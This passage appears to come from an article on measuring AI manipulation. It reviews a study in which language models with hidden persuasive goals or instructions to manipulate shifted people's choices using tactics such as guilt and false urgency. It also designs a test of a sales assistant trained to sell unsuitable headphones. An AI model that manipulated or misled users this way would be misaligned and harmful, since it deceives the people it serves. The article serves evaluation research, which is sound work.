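| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards made it repetitive on health and that the health cards, which claimed to show focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a developer can't assume that a result for one subject in one country holds for other subjects or countries.

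To measure the process, the researchers used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model that only had a hidden goal. The model told to manipulate used the tactics more often but was not reliably better at changing people's minds about a policy.

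Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict their success, but the evidence for this is limited. The gap between 46% and 49% has a margin of error of about six points, so the extra tactics could have changed the views of nearly one person in ten. The researchers also counted tactics only in the policy conversations. It is therefore unknown how often the model used them in the health conversations, where the instruction to manipulate had its clearest effect, with 55% of people changing their preference instead of 41%.

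Results for individual tactics were also mixed. People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No tactic was clearly linked to what people did. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Researchers would have to assign tactics at random to measure their effects.

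The counts are uncertain. The automatic judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, and between experts and ordinary raters it was about 0. With so little agreement on what a guilt trip looks like, a developer shouldn't attach much importance to a small difference in the count.

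The evaluation also can't show whether anyone was harmed. It measured whether people moved in the intended direction, and a move from a safe fund to a risky one may be wise or foolish. The cards were one-sided too, so no group was free of persuasion, and no group talked to a model with an openly declared goal. Both models manipulated people under the hidden-influence account, so the experiment compares two forms of manipulation with one-sided cards.

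### What developers' policies cover

These experiments expand on tests that Google reported in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its strongest models. Akbulut and colleagues write that several other developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents, such as model cards and specifications of how a model should behave. But they say that standards for evaluating manipulation are still at an early stage.

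The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as the AI Act does. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should measure the process as well, because before a release they can reliably observe only what the model does. A rule about process also avoids penalizing true warnings. But a developer who relied on such a rule alone could approve a model that avoids all eight listed tactics and misleads people in another way.

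### A test for one sales assistant

A better experiment would include the groups that earlier studies left out. Suppose the headphone shop recruits adult volunteers and gives each one $60 to buy headphones that they will actually receive. Before talking to the assistant, the volunteers fill in a form about how they will use the headphones. Independent specialists, who never see the conversations, use the form to decide whether the shop's own brand would suit each person. Suppose it suits half of the volunteers.

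The shop then assigns people at random to one of five versions of the assistant:

- **No persuasion.** It describes the products and answers questions, with no brand to promote.
- **Truthful persuasion.** It argues for the shop's brand, but its claims must be accurate and it must mention any drawback that matters to the customer.
- **Sales goal only.** It has an instruction to sell the shop's brand and no honesty rule.
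- **Light training.** It is the sales-goal model after a little training on which conversations led to sales.
- **Heavy training.** It is the same model after much more of that training.

None of these customers learns about the sales goal until after choosing. The results might look like this:

| Version | Chose the shop's brand, good fit | Chose the shop's brand, poor fit | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
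| No persuasion | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Truthful persuasion | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| Sales goal only | 52% | 20% | 36% |
| Light training | 56% | 28% | 42% |
| Heavy training | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of honest argument. It raises sales by 20 percentage points among people whom the brand suits and by only two among the rest, as we would expect if customers are responding to good reasons. The next comparison shows the effect of dropping the honesty rule, which hardly changes sales to people whom the brand suits but raises sales to the rest by eight points.

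Heavy training then raises total sales from 36% to 50%. Ten of those 14 percentage points come from customers whom the brand doesn't suit. A split test that counted only sales would show a large success, and a limit on persuasive effect would apply equally to all 14 points. Comparing customers whom the brand suits with those it doesn't shows that most of the gain came from bad choices.

The specialists will misjudge some people, who may just like the colour, but random assignment spreads them roughly evenly across the groups. To check that learning from sales caused the change, the shop should also train one model for just as long on randomly chosen conversations. If that model sells as many unsuitable headphones, the extra training caused the change, rather than the sales signal.

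A sixth group would get truthful persuasion from an assistant that declares its sales goal at the start. Comparing this group with the truthful group whose assistant hides its goal would show the effect of secrecy. If both groups make the same choices, secrecy did not affect what people bought, although Susser and colleagues would still object to it.

#### Accuracy and detection

The shop should check the assistant's claims against the product specifications, but an assistant can leave out the short battery life without making a false claim. So the shop should also ask every customer questions such as how long the battery lasts and whether the headphones fit over glasses. If customers of the trained assistant get more answers wrong than those of the neutral one, the trained assistant has misled them, even if every sentence was true. Courts already use such surveys to find out what an advertisement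 conveyed.

To measure detection, the shop should first ask customers an open question about how the assistant chose its recommendations, then ask whether it favoured a brand. As in a copy test, the shop can subtract the share who say yes about the neutral assistant from the share who say yes about the assistant being tested. A high detection rate wouldn't rule out manipulation, since a customer can notice a guilt trip and still give in to it.

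#### Choices after disclosure

After the customers choose, the shop tells them about the assistant's instructions and training and lets them swap their headphones for free. Sunstein writes that the mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal", and the shop can measure that feeling by counting swaps. Some customers will swap because they are irritated with any salesman. The swap rate in the truthful group gives a rough estimate of how many, so only the excess above that rate is evidence of manipulation by the trained assistant.

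In the bookshop experiment, a similar disclosure led about one in seven people who had kept their book to change their minds. But people may defend a bad choice because they have already made it, so a low swap rate is weaker evidence than a high one.

#### Delayed follow-up

Two months later, the shop asks how often people use their headphones, whether they still believe anything false about them, and what they would choose now. It should ask everyone, including those who bought another brand. Each assistant sells to a different mix of customers, so asking only buyers of the shop's own brand would compare different kinds of people.

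The follow-up can reverse the first impression of an assistant, because a customer may come to love the headphones a pushy assistant sold them or leave unused a pair they bought from a polite one.

#### Sample size and the decision

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 20% among poorly suited customers, the shop needs about 660 people for each version, half of them a poor fit. If the honesty rule made a difference of only three points, the shop would need about 4,100 for each version. Even with that many, a group that makes up 2% of customers would contribute only about 80 people to each version, so harm confined to that group could easily go unnoticed, as it did in the standard tests of the simulated therapy chatbot.

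The shop should decide before the experiment what result would stop a release. It might reject any assistant that, compared with the truthful version, sells unsuitable headphones at a rate more than three percentage points higher or leaves customers with more false beliefs. The shop has to choose the three-point limit itself, based on how much bad advice it is willing to give, because the limit doesn't follow from any definition of manipulation. A higher price or a medical product would justify a stricter limit.

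### Ethical limits

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the funds, supplements and charities. Afterwards, they told participants the truth in a video and text and made them pass a quiz to show they understood it. The headphone test can use real products because the loss is small and the shop can reverse it. The same design would be unacceptable for loans, medicines or decisions about whether to see a doctor.

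Consent is harder, because a test of hidden influence is no longer fair if people know exactly what the assistant will do. Participants can agree beforehand to talk to an assistant that may be one-sided or misleading, and learn the details later. A company shouldn't skip this step by experimenting on ordinary customers. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein recalls the alarm when Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could affect their emotions.

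Telling participants right away that the assistant misled them also weakens the follow-up, because the shop can't then find out how long their false beliefs would have lasted. The shop should still correct them at once, since waiting two months would leave them believing things the experimenters knew to be false. The follow-up will then measure what remains after a correction. The truthful groups have no false claims to correct, so delaying disclosure there does less harm and can show how quickly ordinary persuasion fades.

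The heavily trained assistant is itself a risk, because anyone who copied it would have a tested tool for selling people things that don't suit them. The shop should keep it off its public website, test it on simulated customers before real ones, and stop the experiment early if participants become distressed.

The people most likely to be hurt are also the hardest to include in experiments, because an ethics committee would probably refuse to let researchers expose lonely, ill or indebted people to an assistant trained to exploit them. Researchers can use simulated customers instead, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation of these people's behaviour. In the synthetic conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated, the model told to manipulate used the listed tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real people.
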